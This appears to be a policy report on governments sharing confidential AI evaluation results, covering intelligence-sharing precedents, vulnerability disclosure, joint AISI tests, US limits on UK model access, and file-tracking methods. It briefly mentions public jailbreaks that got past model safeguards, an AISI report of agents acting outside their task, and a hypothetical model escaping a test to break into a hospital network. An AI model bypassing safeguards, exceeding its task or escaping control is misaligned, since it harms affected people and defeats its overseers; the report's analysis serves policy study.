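Less than two weeks before the bombing, Trump had met Russia's foreign minister and its ambassador in the White House. The Washington Post reported that he told them about an Islamic State plot to hide bombs in laptops on aircraft. The information had come from an ally that had not agreed to share it with Russia. The New York Times, citing current and former officials, identified the ally as Israel.

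Neither government confirmed that account. Trump's national security adviser called the Post's story false "as reported", and the next day defended the conversation as "wholly appropriate". Trump said he had an absolute right to share facts about terrorism and airline safety with Russia. He was probably correct under American law, which gives a president very wide authority over classified information, but that authority did not amount to Israel's consent.

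Israel's defence minister, Avigdor Lieberman, said soon afterwards that Israel had made a "spot repair" to its sharing with the US. He did not say what had changed or for how long. He also described the two countries' cooperation as unprecedented.

These leaks called for different precautions. In Manchester's case, a shorter list of readers might have helped, because fewer officials would have had anything to leak. But no list of readers can exclude the head of the recipient's government. A testing institute that sends a result to a partner's institute should assume that the partner's head of government can see it and may use it in a negotiation.

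### Originators that held back in 2025

Originator control also lets a sender withdraw permission it has already given. The US reportedly did this in March 2025. The UK, Australia and New Zealand had been sending Ukraine American intelligence reports that the US had marked as releasable to it, and according to the Daily Mail, Washington ordered them to stop until further notice. Ukrainska Pravda's *US bans intelligence sharing with Ukraine* (2025) repeated the story and noted that the Daily Mail is a tabloid that usually follows normal standards in reporting facts.

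The evidence is better for the American government's own pause in sharing intelligence with Ukraine. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) reports that the pause lasted from 3 to 11 March and that the CIA's director confirmed it. The Belfer Center (2025) notes that sharing reportedly resumed after Ukraine agreed to a 30-day ceasefire. Neither Ukraine nor the allies had broken a caveat. The US was putting pressure on Ukraine, and if the Daily Mail was right, the allies' promise to respect American markings helped it do so.

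Something similar may have happened in October 2026. Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that a Russian ballistic missile had hit Kyiv without the usual warning from Ukraine's partners. Military Times' *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (2026) also quotes Ukrainian officials as saying that SpaceX had restricted the military version of its Starlink satellite service. Trump denied any interruption. On 18 October Zelenskyy said that American intelligence had stopped briefly and then resumed (EconoTimes, *US Resumes Intelligence Sharing With Ukraine After Brief Pause*). A day later Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, denied that there had been any pause (Euronews, *Rubio denies there was any pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine*, 2026).

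This time the US did not ask Britain to stop passing intelligence to Ukraine, according to sources quoted by The Times of London. That account comes through RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026) and deserves caution, because RIA Novosti is a Russian state news agency with an obvious interest in the subject.

The Dutch spoke much more openly about limiting what they share. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services, Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they now decided case by case what to share with the US. They were worried about political interference in intelligence and about human rights violations. "That we sometimes don't tell things anymore, that is true," Reesink said, as translated in DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025). Neither man could rule out that raw data about Dutch citizens still reached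 the Americans.

Meanwhile, the services were sharing more with other northern European countries, including raw data. In January 2026 the incoming Dutch government proposed a European equivalent of the Five Eyes, according to a Politico report relayed by European Pravda's *В Нидерландах хотят более тесного обмена разведданными между европейскими странами* (2026). In April 2026 Reesink said he wanted Europe to stand on its own feet but that ties with the US were still strong, according to the Straits Times' *Europe should focus on own security as global threats mount*.

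The British case concerned how a partner used shared intelligence. For years the UK had helped the US find boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, so that the US Coast Guard could stop them, arrest the crews and seize the drugs. In September 2025 American forces began destroying such boats and killing the people on board. CNN reported in November that the UK had stopped sharing this intelligence more than a month earlier, because British officials thought the attacks were illegal and did not want to take part. The British embassy in Washington did not comment, according to Avaz's *Velika Britanija obustavlja razmjenu obavještajnih podataka sa SAD*, and Rubio called CNN's story false.

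Any British limit was evidently narrow. In WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence* (2025), CNN's reporter said it covered the suspected drug boats, not British intelligence in general. Overton's *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes* (2026), published by a campaign group, reports that defence ministry records show British personnel serving on American warships in the Caribbean during the attacks. Jamaica Gleaner's *US military says it killed four in strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat* (2026) reports that the Americans had killed at least 227 people in 68 attacks by late August 2026. Withholding British intelligence had not stopped the campaign, though it may have kept the UK from contributing to it.

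*Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure* (2026), a commentary in The Contrarian, points out that American and European agencies kept sharing intelligence through earlier quarrels, including the one over the Iraq war. It treats the newer limits as a sign that political disputes now reach further into intelligence work. The evidence from 2025 supports a milder version of this claim, since the Dutch and reported British limits covered only part of what each country shared, and the agencies continued to work together.

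The British case applies well to AI, where a recipient could likewise use details of a flaw shared for defence to mount an attack, without passing them to anyone. If the UK's only complaint is that the purpose changed, it needs to have put the original purpose in writing.

### Software flaws

A software company that has found a flaw faces the same choice as a testing institute. It can warn the people who need to defend themselves, but each person it warns could leak the flaw before users have a fix.

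Microsoft started the Microsoft Active Protections Program in 2008. Through it, the company tells selected security firms about flaws before it releases the fixes, so that their products can block attacks immediately. The firms sign confidentiality agreements. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its agreement after attack code for a Windows flaw leaked.

The programme came under suspicion again in 2025. That May, a researcher at a hacking contest in Berlin demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Dustin Childs, whose group at the security firm Trend Micro ran the contest, said that Microsoft had warned the programme's members about the flaw on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attacks on 7 July. It released an incomplete fix the next day, and hackers went on to break into hundreds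 of organisations. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China.

Bloomberg reported in late July that Microsoft was investigating whether the programme had leaked the details. The timing makes a leak a reasonable suspicion, because nobody could have worked out the attack from a fix that Microsoft had not yet released. But the hackers might have found the flaw themselves or learned of it from someone outside the programme.

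In August, Microsoft told Bloomberg that some members of the programme would no longer receive sample attack code. They would instead get a general written description at the same time as the fix. The change applied to firms in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Microsoft had not yet said what its investigation had found, but it considered those countries' laws sufficient reason to share less.

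The Chinese rule, which dates from September 2021, requires companies to report flaws in the network products they provide to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. It also bars people from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. The ministry shares the reports with other parts of the government. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws, though outsiders cannot easily trace a particular attack to a particular report.

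It is less clear whether the two-day deadline applies to a Chinese security firm that learns of a flaw in Microsoft's product, because the duty falls on the product's provider. But the ministry has shown that it expects cooperation anyway. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that much of the internet uses, and followed normal industry practice by telling the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also reported the flaw promptly to the government, a penalty that other Chinese companies will have noticed.

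The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires a manufacturer that learns someone is exploiting a flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the starting date. Both reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team must then inform its counterparts in every member state where the product is on sale, which may be all 27.

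More than 50 security experts had objected to an earlier draft in a 2023 open letter. They warned that dozens of government agencies would hold a constantly updated collection of unfixed flaws, which hackers would want to steal and intelligence services might want to use. They asked for a ban on using the reports for spying or attacks.

Under the final Act, the first national team to receive a report can delay sharing it with the others in exceptional circumstances, on justified security grounds and for no longer than is strictly necessary. The manufacturer can request a delay. The team must immediately give ENISA its reasons and say when it will pass the report on. In a few especially sensitive cases, such as when spreading the details would create an imminent and serious risk, even ENISA at first receives only a general description. The Act required the European Commission to write more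 detailed conditions for these delays.

The risk of a leak depends on how long a flaw stays unfixed. At the illustrative rate used earlier, each of 27 national teams has an independent 2% chance per year of leaking a flaw. The chance that at least one leaks it is then about 42% over a year, but about 2% over the two weeks before a fix arrives. A sender that expects a quick fix can reasonably tell many partners. If no fix is coming, it should tell fewer of them or leave out how the attack works.

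A test that finds a flaw in someone's software fits this comparison almost exactly. But the Act's reporting duty would often not apply, because it covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and AISI may be the first to find one. Weaknesses in a model's safeguards also fit fairly well if the developer can fix them on its own servers. The comparison fails for elicitation methods because no company can patch them.

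### Comparing the cases

The table sorts the cases by the main reason that protection failed. "Ability" includes a government's ability to control its own officials and scientists.

| Case | Restriction | What happened | Effect on sharing | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear cut-off, 1946 | Quebec Agreement required consent for third parties | Congress barred most sharing | About 12 years for weapon designs | Law, on the sender's side |
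| Klaus Fuchs | Wartime secrecy and British security checks | A scientist the British had cleared spied for Moscow | Talks collapsed; limited exchange from 1955 | Ability |
| Maher Arar, 2001–02 | None attached, against police policy | US very likely used false information to remove him | No announced break | The sender's own carelessness |
| Plot disclosed to Russia, 2017 | Ally's consent, reportedly | Trump reportedly told Russian officials | An Israeli "spot repair" of unknown length | Will |
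| Manchester bombing, 2017 | British control over publication | American officials leaked to the press | About a day, for police information | Ability |
| Ukraine, March 2025 | US consent for allies to pass on intelligence | US reportedly withdrew it | Eight days for direct US sharing | None; the originator changed its mind |
| Dutch limits, 2025 | Case-by-case decisions | Dutch services feared misuse | No announced end | Will, feared |
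| Caribbean boats, 2025 | Help with arrests and seizures | US began killing the crews | No announced end to the reported limit | Will |
| Log4j, 2021 | Custom of telling the maker first | Chinese ministry punished a company that had followed it | Six months' suspension from a partnership | Law |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Confidentiality agreements | Hackers attacked a day before the fix; leak unproven | Some members lost early details | Unknown; Microsoft's response was to law |

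Security agreements deal best with failures of ability, since they require clearances, locked storage and reports of any loss. They did little to prevent failures of will, because the people who decided to use the information were entitled to read it. Failures of law are easier to foresee than failures of will, because anyone can read the Chinese rule before sending a document to a Chinese company. Israel could hardly have predicted a conversation in the White House.

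The table cannot be used to estimate how often partners break their promises, because it includes only failures that became public. Fuchs confessed, newspapers printed the Manchester photographs, and Canada held an inquiry after a man came home from a Syrian prison. Thousands of secrets that partners kept left no such public record, and neither did breaches that nobody discovered. The record of punishments is biased in the same way, since a service that punishes an ally by sending it less informative reports does not announce it.

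The quick recoveries may not happen with AI either. The UK and the US have depended on each other's intelligence since the Second World War, so both would lose a lot if they stopped sharing. Governments have exchanged AI test results for only about three years, mostly on a small scale. An institute that caught a partner leaking would lose little if it stopped sharing, which makes its threat to stop more believable but also makes a lasting break more likely.

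In most of these cases two governments could settle the matter between themselves, but a testing institute also has to satisfy the developer. In 2025 Microsoft cut back what it gave some firms because of where they were based, while the cause of the leak was still uncertain. A developer with similar doubts about AISI's foreign partners could give AISI less.

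## How have governments handled frontier AI models and test results so far?

Governments have mostly avoided the problem of onward transfer by sharing little worth passing on. In their published joint tests, they used public models or public questions, or each government got the model directly from its developer. In 2026 the US began to influence which foreigners could use the strongest American models, and that access determines whether a foreign institute has any results of its own to share.

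### The joint tests of 2024 and 2025

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 and published their findings four weeks later (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They ran their tests separately but worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. They compared the model with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, all of which were already publicly available.

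*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, by US AISI and UK AISI, shows that the US institute took all its test sets from public sources, while the UK institute relied heavily on tests it kept private.

| Subject | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Public multiple-choice research questions | Findings not published |
| Cyber | 40 public challenges | 15 public challenges and 32 private ones |
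| Software and AI development | Public challenges in improving AI models | Private tests |
| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks | Public and private jailbreaks |

The published results showed that the new model solved 36% of the British cyber tasks at "apprentice" level, compared with 29% for the best of the other models, but did not reveal what the private tasks were. Both institutes also said they could often get around the safeguards they tested, which was not surprising in 2024 and gave attackers no new method.

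Only the British biology findings from this test look like a secret worth protecting. The institutes did not say in their summary why the UK withheld them, or whether the American team had seen them. If it had, a confidential result passed from the UK to the US in 2024 on terms that nobody has published.

The model was also confidential, since Anthropic had not yet released it. But neither government had to share it with the other, because each institute had access under its own agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic knew who was testing its model and could have refused either institute. The two institutes used the same arrangement in December 2024, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

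The Network's first joint exercise was even more cautious. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, on three public benchmarks. These covered school maths problems, reading comprehension, and general questions in fourteen languages. The members knew that models already did very well on at least two of the three. They wanted to practise working together and did not expect to learn anything about the model.

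The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model's first score on the maths problems was 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. By exchanging code and output logs and reading the transcripts together, the three teams traced the differences to how each team's software picked out the model's answers and how long it allowed those answers to be. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

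That initial gap of 6.5 percentage points is nearly as large as the 7 points by which Claude beat its closest rival on the British cyber tasks. A government that received only the headline scores could easily have mistaken a software error for a real difference. The teams found the error by sharing transcripts and code, which are much harder to share when the test involves breaking into networks.

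The second exercise, in 2025, tested two open-weight models with translated prompts in ten languages. The third, which the Network reported in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cyber skills and leaks of sensitive information. It used tasks from public benchmarks and included both open and closed models. The aim was to improve testing methods, not rank models, according to the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

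The UK, Singapore and Japan led the third exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. Australia's list of participants does not include the US. Australia also brought in researchers from five other organisations, including a university institute and Mileva Security Labs. This did no harm because the test material was public, but if it had been confidential, an ordinary staffing decision by one member would have given it to five more organisations.

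The choice of material therefore largely removed the need for a caveat. The exercises show that ten governments with very different relationships can compare methods, but they provide almost no evidence about whether those governments can keep each other's secrets. AISI and CAISI made a similar choice in July 2026, when they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that they could test without any American company's permission.

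### Washington's say over who gets the models

Until mid-2026, American developers chose their own early users. Anthropic gave Mythos, its model with strong cyber skills, to members of a group called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. The US government could test models early through CAISI, which had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But testing a model gave CAISI no say over who else could use it.

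The export-control directive to Anthropic in June abruptly changed that and affected people defending computer networks in allied countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model.

President Trump's June order required a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it together. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI companies, security firms, banks and utilities are to use it to coordinate their work on the many flaws that new models are finding. Officials want to confirm that each flaw is real, avoid duplicate work, and have government and industry engineers fix the most urgent flaws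 first.

Gold Eagle will therefore collect one of the most sensitive kinds of evaluation result. The White House declined to name the companies involved, but described them as "open-source software partners and American critical infrastructure companies". That description leaves out foreign governments and utilities, which run much of the same open-source software. They will benefit once a fix is public, but until then an American power company may know about a flaw before a British one does.

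Three days after the launch, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that both companies needed explicit government approval for their partner lists. One source said Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of those approvals. A White House official disputed this, telling CNBC that companies' participation was "voluntary" and denying that the government approved AI releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* finds the official account hard to reconcile with what had happened to Anthropic.

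Both accounts could be partly true. The June order did not create a licensing system, so the official may have been right that no law required a company to submit its list. But a developer that remembered the June directive would think hard before refusing a voluntary request.

OpenAI said in June that it would limit new models to "trusted partners" to comply with government requests, so officials were clearly influencing access. The evidence is weaker for CNBC's claim that officials approve each list, which rests on unnamed sources. In September, companies still could not tell how the government chose its trusted partners, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

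In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026), US senators warned about models "limited to government-approved users based on non-public requirements". They thought that allies might begin to doubt whether American systems would be available when needed, and that Chinese developers would gain from this.

### Mythos 5.1 and the request to leave AISI out

AISI was one of the first outside organisations to test Anthropic's models. On 16 June, four days after the export-control directive, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

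Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, on 1 September and announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The UK's AISI did not get access, but the Financial Times reported that comparable American testers did. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

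The nationality rule alone does not explain the decision. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a government review, yet AISI could still test it. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. In its announcement, the company said only that it was working with the US government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad.

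AISI was already under pressure from Parliament for another reason. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, had been trying since July to arrange a meeting with AISI for an inquiry into AI, business and work. On 7 September, he complained that AISI had finally offered a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to the committee that month that his institute did not have Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes him as saying that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability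 jumps".

This defence was only partly fair. An institute can learn a lot about the general state of AI from one company's best model, but not whether another company's safeguards work.

On 24 September, two days after Trump met Burnham at the United Nations in New York, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

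A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to review new models and make sure its own systems were safe before sharing the models with partners. The official said the policy also applied "because they're American companies" and had covered every new frontier model.

The security reason makes sense if a model can find flaws in software that American agencies use. Testing it in the United States first gives those agencies time to fix the flaws before more people can look for them. But this reasoning also depends on a copy in London adding to the danger, and AISI would use that copy to find the same kinds of flaw and could report them to Washington.

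The claim that this had always been the policy is harder to assess. In 2026, AISI had tested Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before their release. That fits the official's account only if American testers finished with each model first and then let AISI have it in time to test it before release. If so, the rule had caused no visible trouble until Mythos 5.1. Alternatively, officials may have tightened the policy in September and described it as an old one.

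A review that takes a few weeks can defeat the purpose of a pre-release test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats these as the models at issue. If AISI received any of them after a later American review, customers would already have had access to it, and attackers could already have exploited any weakness AISI found.

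The American request covered new models, not the results AISI already held. No official quoted in the coverage accused AISI of leaking a result or giving one to another country. They also did not cite AISI's security trouble, although its August report of agents acting outside their task would have been an obvious argument. Their quoted reasons were about who should test first, and would have applied even to a foreign institute with a perfect record.

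The dispute ended informally, as it had begun. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph partly credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked.

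Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. That was weak evidence of a reversal, because the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence came a month later, when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its launch and ran it on the Zero Energy range. Neither the announcement nor the test shows whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

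British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond that one model. When a reporter asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said anyone relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he cited conversations rather than a written guarantee.

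The US could have reduced the damage by sharing its own findings on Mythos 5.1 with the British government. That would have warned Britain about new dangers without giving it the model. None of the reports mentions such an exchange. If it did not happen, British defenders had neither the model nor the warnings.

### Britain's agreement with Canada and its offer to other countries

The day after Narayan's speech, the UK and Canada renewed an AI security partnership that dates from May 2024. In an announcement published by the Cabinet Office, they promised to work together on security standards and to hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them. They also said they would explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities".

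The most important clause for onward transfer covers improving information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". A report sent through an intelligence channel goes to officials with security clearances, on approved systems, under long-standing rules on who may pass it on. The sender doesn't have to negotiate those protections again for AI. The clause is the clearest public sign that two governments expect some of the AI information they share to need such protection.

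The protections may keep a British finding from the person best able to judge it, because Canada's AI Safety Institute is a civilian body and that person may be a researcher there without the clearance to read it. The two governments also did not explain what counts as sensitive reporting, including whether it covers a full evaluation result or only an intelligence agency's summary of one. Nor did they mention the developers, whose consent AISI may need before it sends their information to Ottawa by any channel.

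Coordinated evaluations could avoid some of the risk of onward sharing if, as in 2024, each institute gets access from the developer and runs its own tests. Staff exchanges are harder to control, because a Canadian evaluator, for example, will go home knowing AISI's elicitation methods.

On 30 November Burnham made a much broader offer. In a statement published by 10 Downing Street, he said he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries to help make frontier models safe.

 

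In the same statement, 10 Downing Street said Burnham would use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and that AISI would publish proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami.

Burnham did not list the countries or say whether they would receive test results. The offer could mean that AISI runs a test for another government and reports a score, which would reveal little. It could also mean teaching foreign officials to test models themselves. That expertise is largely elicitation methods, which are much more sensitive than a score. The G20 includes China and Russia, so the UK will have to decide which members can have which kind of help.

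The offer could also strain AISI's relations with the American developers it depends on for models. AISI had just seen how quickly Washington could interrupt that access. American officials who were uneasy about one foreign institute testing a new model will want to know how many others could learn about it through AISI. AISI could address that concern by teaching only on open-weight models, which would let a foreign team learn to test models without access to an American company's secrets.

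### What the US and China have agreed to tell each other

The US and China agreed in late September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the talks. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said they had already held a first session on AI's risks and benefits and planned another before the end of November.

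Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in November that he expected the two countries to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before developers release them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He described a hope rather than an agreement, and he did not mention exchanging test results. Best practices could be as harmless as the guidance that the Network already publishes.

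The incident channel could carry more sensitive information. Bessent said it should let either country promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving AI. But neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The next round of talks had not yet taken place when that article appeared on 17 November.

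In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He thought both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify. He also expected the channel's survival to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

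If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would need to know which systems the model had reached and how to shut it out. A full account would also show the Chinese government what the model can do, and might reveal an unfixed flaw in software that American hospitals use. The US could withhold those details, but the hospital might not be able to keep the model out without knowing how it got in. Caveats would not solve this, because neither government could trust the other to honor them.

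### Caveats or withholding at the source?

None of these episodes includes a documented case of a government passing on another's confidential AI evaluation result without consent. This is weak evidence that caveats work, because the joint exercises gave participants almost nothing confidential to pass on, and a partner that misused a real secret would be unlikely to announce it.

Public evidence suggests that governments have relied more on withholding at the source than on caveats. They chose public benchmarks for the Network's exercises, the UK kept its biology findings out of the 2024 report, and the US held back whole models. This evidence is lopsided, however, because a refusal to share a model makes news when the institute, its ministers and the developer all notice, while a restricted report that reaches Ottawa and stays there leaves no public trace. The Five Eyes clause suggests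 that British and Canadian officials expect to send such reports, so caveats may matter more in practice than news coverage suggests.

Withholding appeals to a sender that cannot check what its partner does, because it works whether or not the partner is honest and doesn't depend on discovering a breach. The US also asked for a delay, not a permanent ban, which fits the fact that software flaws lose their value once users have installed a fix.

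But withholding a model from partners also removes a check on the test results. In 2024 the Singaporean, British and American teams found mistakes by testing the same model and comparing their work. If only American agencies test a new model and they make a similar mistake, it may go unnoticed. Sharing a caveated result is a poor substitute for sharing the model, because a partner without access to the model can question the American findings but cannot repeat the test.

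## Can technical measures track or limit where a result goes?

Technical measures can show who opened a file and keep other people out, but they cannot control what a reader does afterwards. They can still give a sender much more than the usual security agreement, under which the sender may have only a record that the report arrived.

### A chain of custody for one report

Suppose AISI sends Japan its hypothetical report on power companies' control systems. A chain of custody could have six steps:

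1. A hash. AISI runs the file through a public formula that produces a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. If Japan's copy has the same hash as AISI's, the two files are identical. The hash does not show who wrote the report or whether its findings are right.

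2. A digital signature. AISI signs the hash with a secret key, and Japan checks the signature with a matching public key. This proves that somebody with AISI's secret key approved exactly this file, though that person could have stolen the key. Signing has an awkward side effect, because if the report leaks with its signature attached, a newspaper or a hostile intelligence service can confirm that it is genuine.

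3. A release label. AISI attaches its terms in a form that software can read, for example "Japan's testing institute and cyber agency only, until June 2027". If the signature covers the label, Japan can tell whether anyone has changed the terms. A reader can still ignore them.

4. A key for each recipient. AISI encrypts the report and gives each named reader a separate key, so a thief who copies only the encrypted file gets nothing useful. The key identifies an account, not the person at the keyboard. Once the file is open, the reader can photograph the screen.

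5. An access log. A server records every time a key opens the report. If each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, nobody can delete one from the middle without breaking the sequence. Japan could still rewrite the whole log if it ran the server, so AISI would want its own copy of each entry as it arrives.

6. An audit. Somebody compares the log with the list of permitted readers and asks about anything odd, such as an official who opened the report forty times. This can catch carelessness and unapproved readers. An official who described the report to a friend would look like any other reader.

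Tracking usually ends when an analyst summarises the report. The summary is a new file with a new hash, and nothing links it to AISI unless the analyst adds the link. AISI could ask Japan to use software that copies the label into any document quoting the report, but the software would not detect a paraphrased finding.

### Labels and keys that travel with a file

NATO's STANAG 4774 standard sets out how to write a machine-readable label, and STANAG 4778 sets out how to bind it to the data. A label can give a classification, limit release to named countries or organisations, and set a date for review or expiry, according to *Data centric security and NATO confidentiality labelling*, a sponsored article in Army Technology. If the label on an evaluation report did not allow release to South Korea, software at the edge of a Japanese network could stop someone from emailing it to Seoul.

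A marking printed on a document does not limit where the document goes. The Network's guidance on automated testing, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), is marked "OFFICIAL", but anyone can read it on the Singapore institute's website. This does no harm because the guidance contains no secrets.

Labels work only on systems with software that enforces them. The Zero Trust Data Format (ZTDF) addresses this by encrypting the file and packaging it with the sender's conditions for access. AISI might require a reader to be Japanese, work at the testing institute and hold a security clearance. When someone tries to open the report, their computer requests the key from a server, which issues it only if the person meets the conditions. AISI can tighten the conditions later to keep out new readers, but this has no effect on people who have already read the report.

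AISI cannot check most of these attributes and relies on Japan to confirm who works where and who has a clearance. A government that wanted to show the report to a company's engineer could register the engineer as a member of its institute. The format therefore protects well against theft and mistakes but poorly against a government that has decided to break its promise.

Allied militaries are adopting these tools, but it is hard to tell how widely they use them. NATO's *NISP Vol3 v15 release* includes both label standards in a set of specifications for networks that allies share on missions. According to the companion volume, *NISP Vol2 v15 release*, the list leaves out individual countries' reservations, so it doesn't show which countries have implemented the standards.

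According to Virtru (2025), the Five Eyes and other allies are adopting ACP 240, a military standard built around ZTDF. Virtru is an American company that sells data security software, so it has an interest in the format's success. Its *Trusted Data Format Highlighted as Interoperability Standard* also quotes NSA guidance that organisations "should standardize" on a scheme such as ZTDF, but this advice is not evidence that they have done so.

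GovConExec reports that the US has discussed the wider security approach with the UK, Canada, Australia, Germany, France, Japan and South Korea. All except Germany also belong to the Network. But these efforts concern military systems, and a civilian testing institute may have no connection to them.

### A different copy for each partner

AISI can make each copy of the report slightly different, for example by writing "begin" in some copies and "start" in others, so that it can try to tell whose copy it was if the report turns up in a newspaper. Each place with two versions doubles the number of distinct copies, so *m* places can distinguish 2^*m* recipients. Three places are enough for only eight partners, so ten partners need four.

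AISI could make a leaked report traceable by varying four of its words between partners. It would number its partners from 1 to 10 and write each number as four binary digits, one for each word, with 0 for the word's first version and 1 for its second. Partner 3 is 0011, so its copy would use the first version of the first two words and the second version of the last two. A leaked copy with that pattern would be the one sent to partner 3.

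This fails if two partners compare copies. Partner 3 has 0011 and partner 5 has 0101, so they can see that the second and third places differ. By choosing a version for each of those places, they can produce 0001, which belongs to partner 1, or 0111, which belongs to partner 7. AISI would then accuse a government that had done nothing wrong. Partners could also discover the marks by accident, if two institutes compared hashes to check that they had the same report and found that the hashes differed.

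Codes that resist this kind of collusion use many more marks. Boneh and Shaw presented an early one in the 1990s in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*. Their code's length grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), so doubling the colluders requires about sixteen times as many marks. Tardos reduced this to the square in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003), so doubling the colluders requires about four times as many. He also proved that no code could do much better.

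In Tardos's method, the sender chooses at random how common each version of a word will be, then assigns the versions to recipients at random in those proportions. When a copy leaks, the sender gives every recipient a score. Suppose each recipient had a one in ten chance of getting "start" at some place, and the leaked copy says "start". A recipient whose own copy has "start" gains 3 points there, and everyone else loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient's expected score there is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. The colluders had to build the leaked copy from their own versions, so their combined score keeps rising over many places. The sender accuses anyone whose score passes a threshold.

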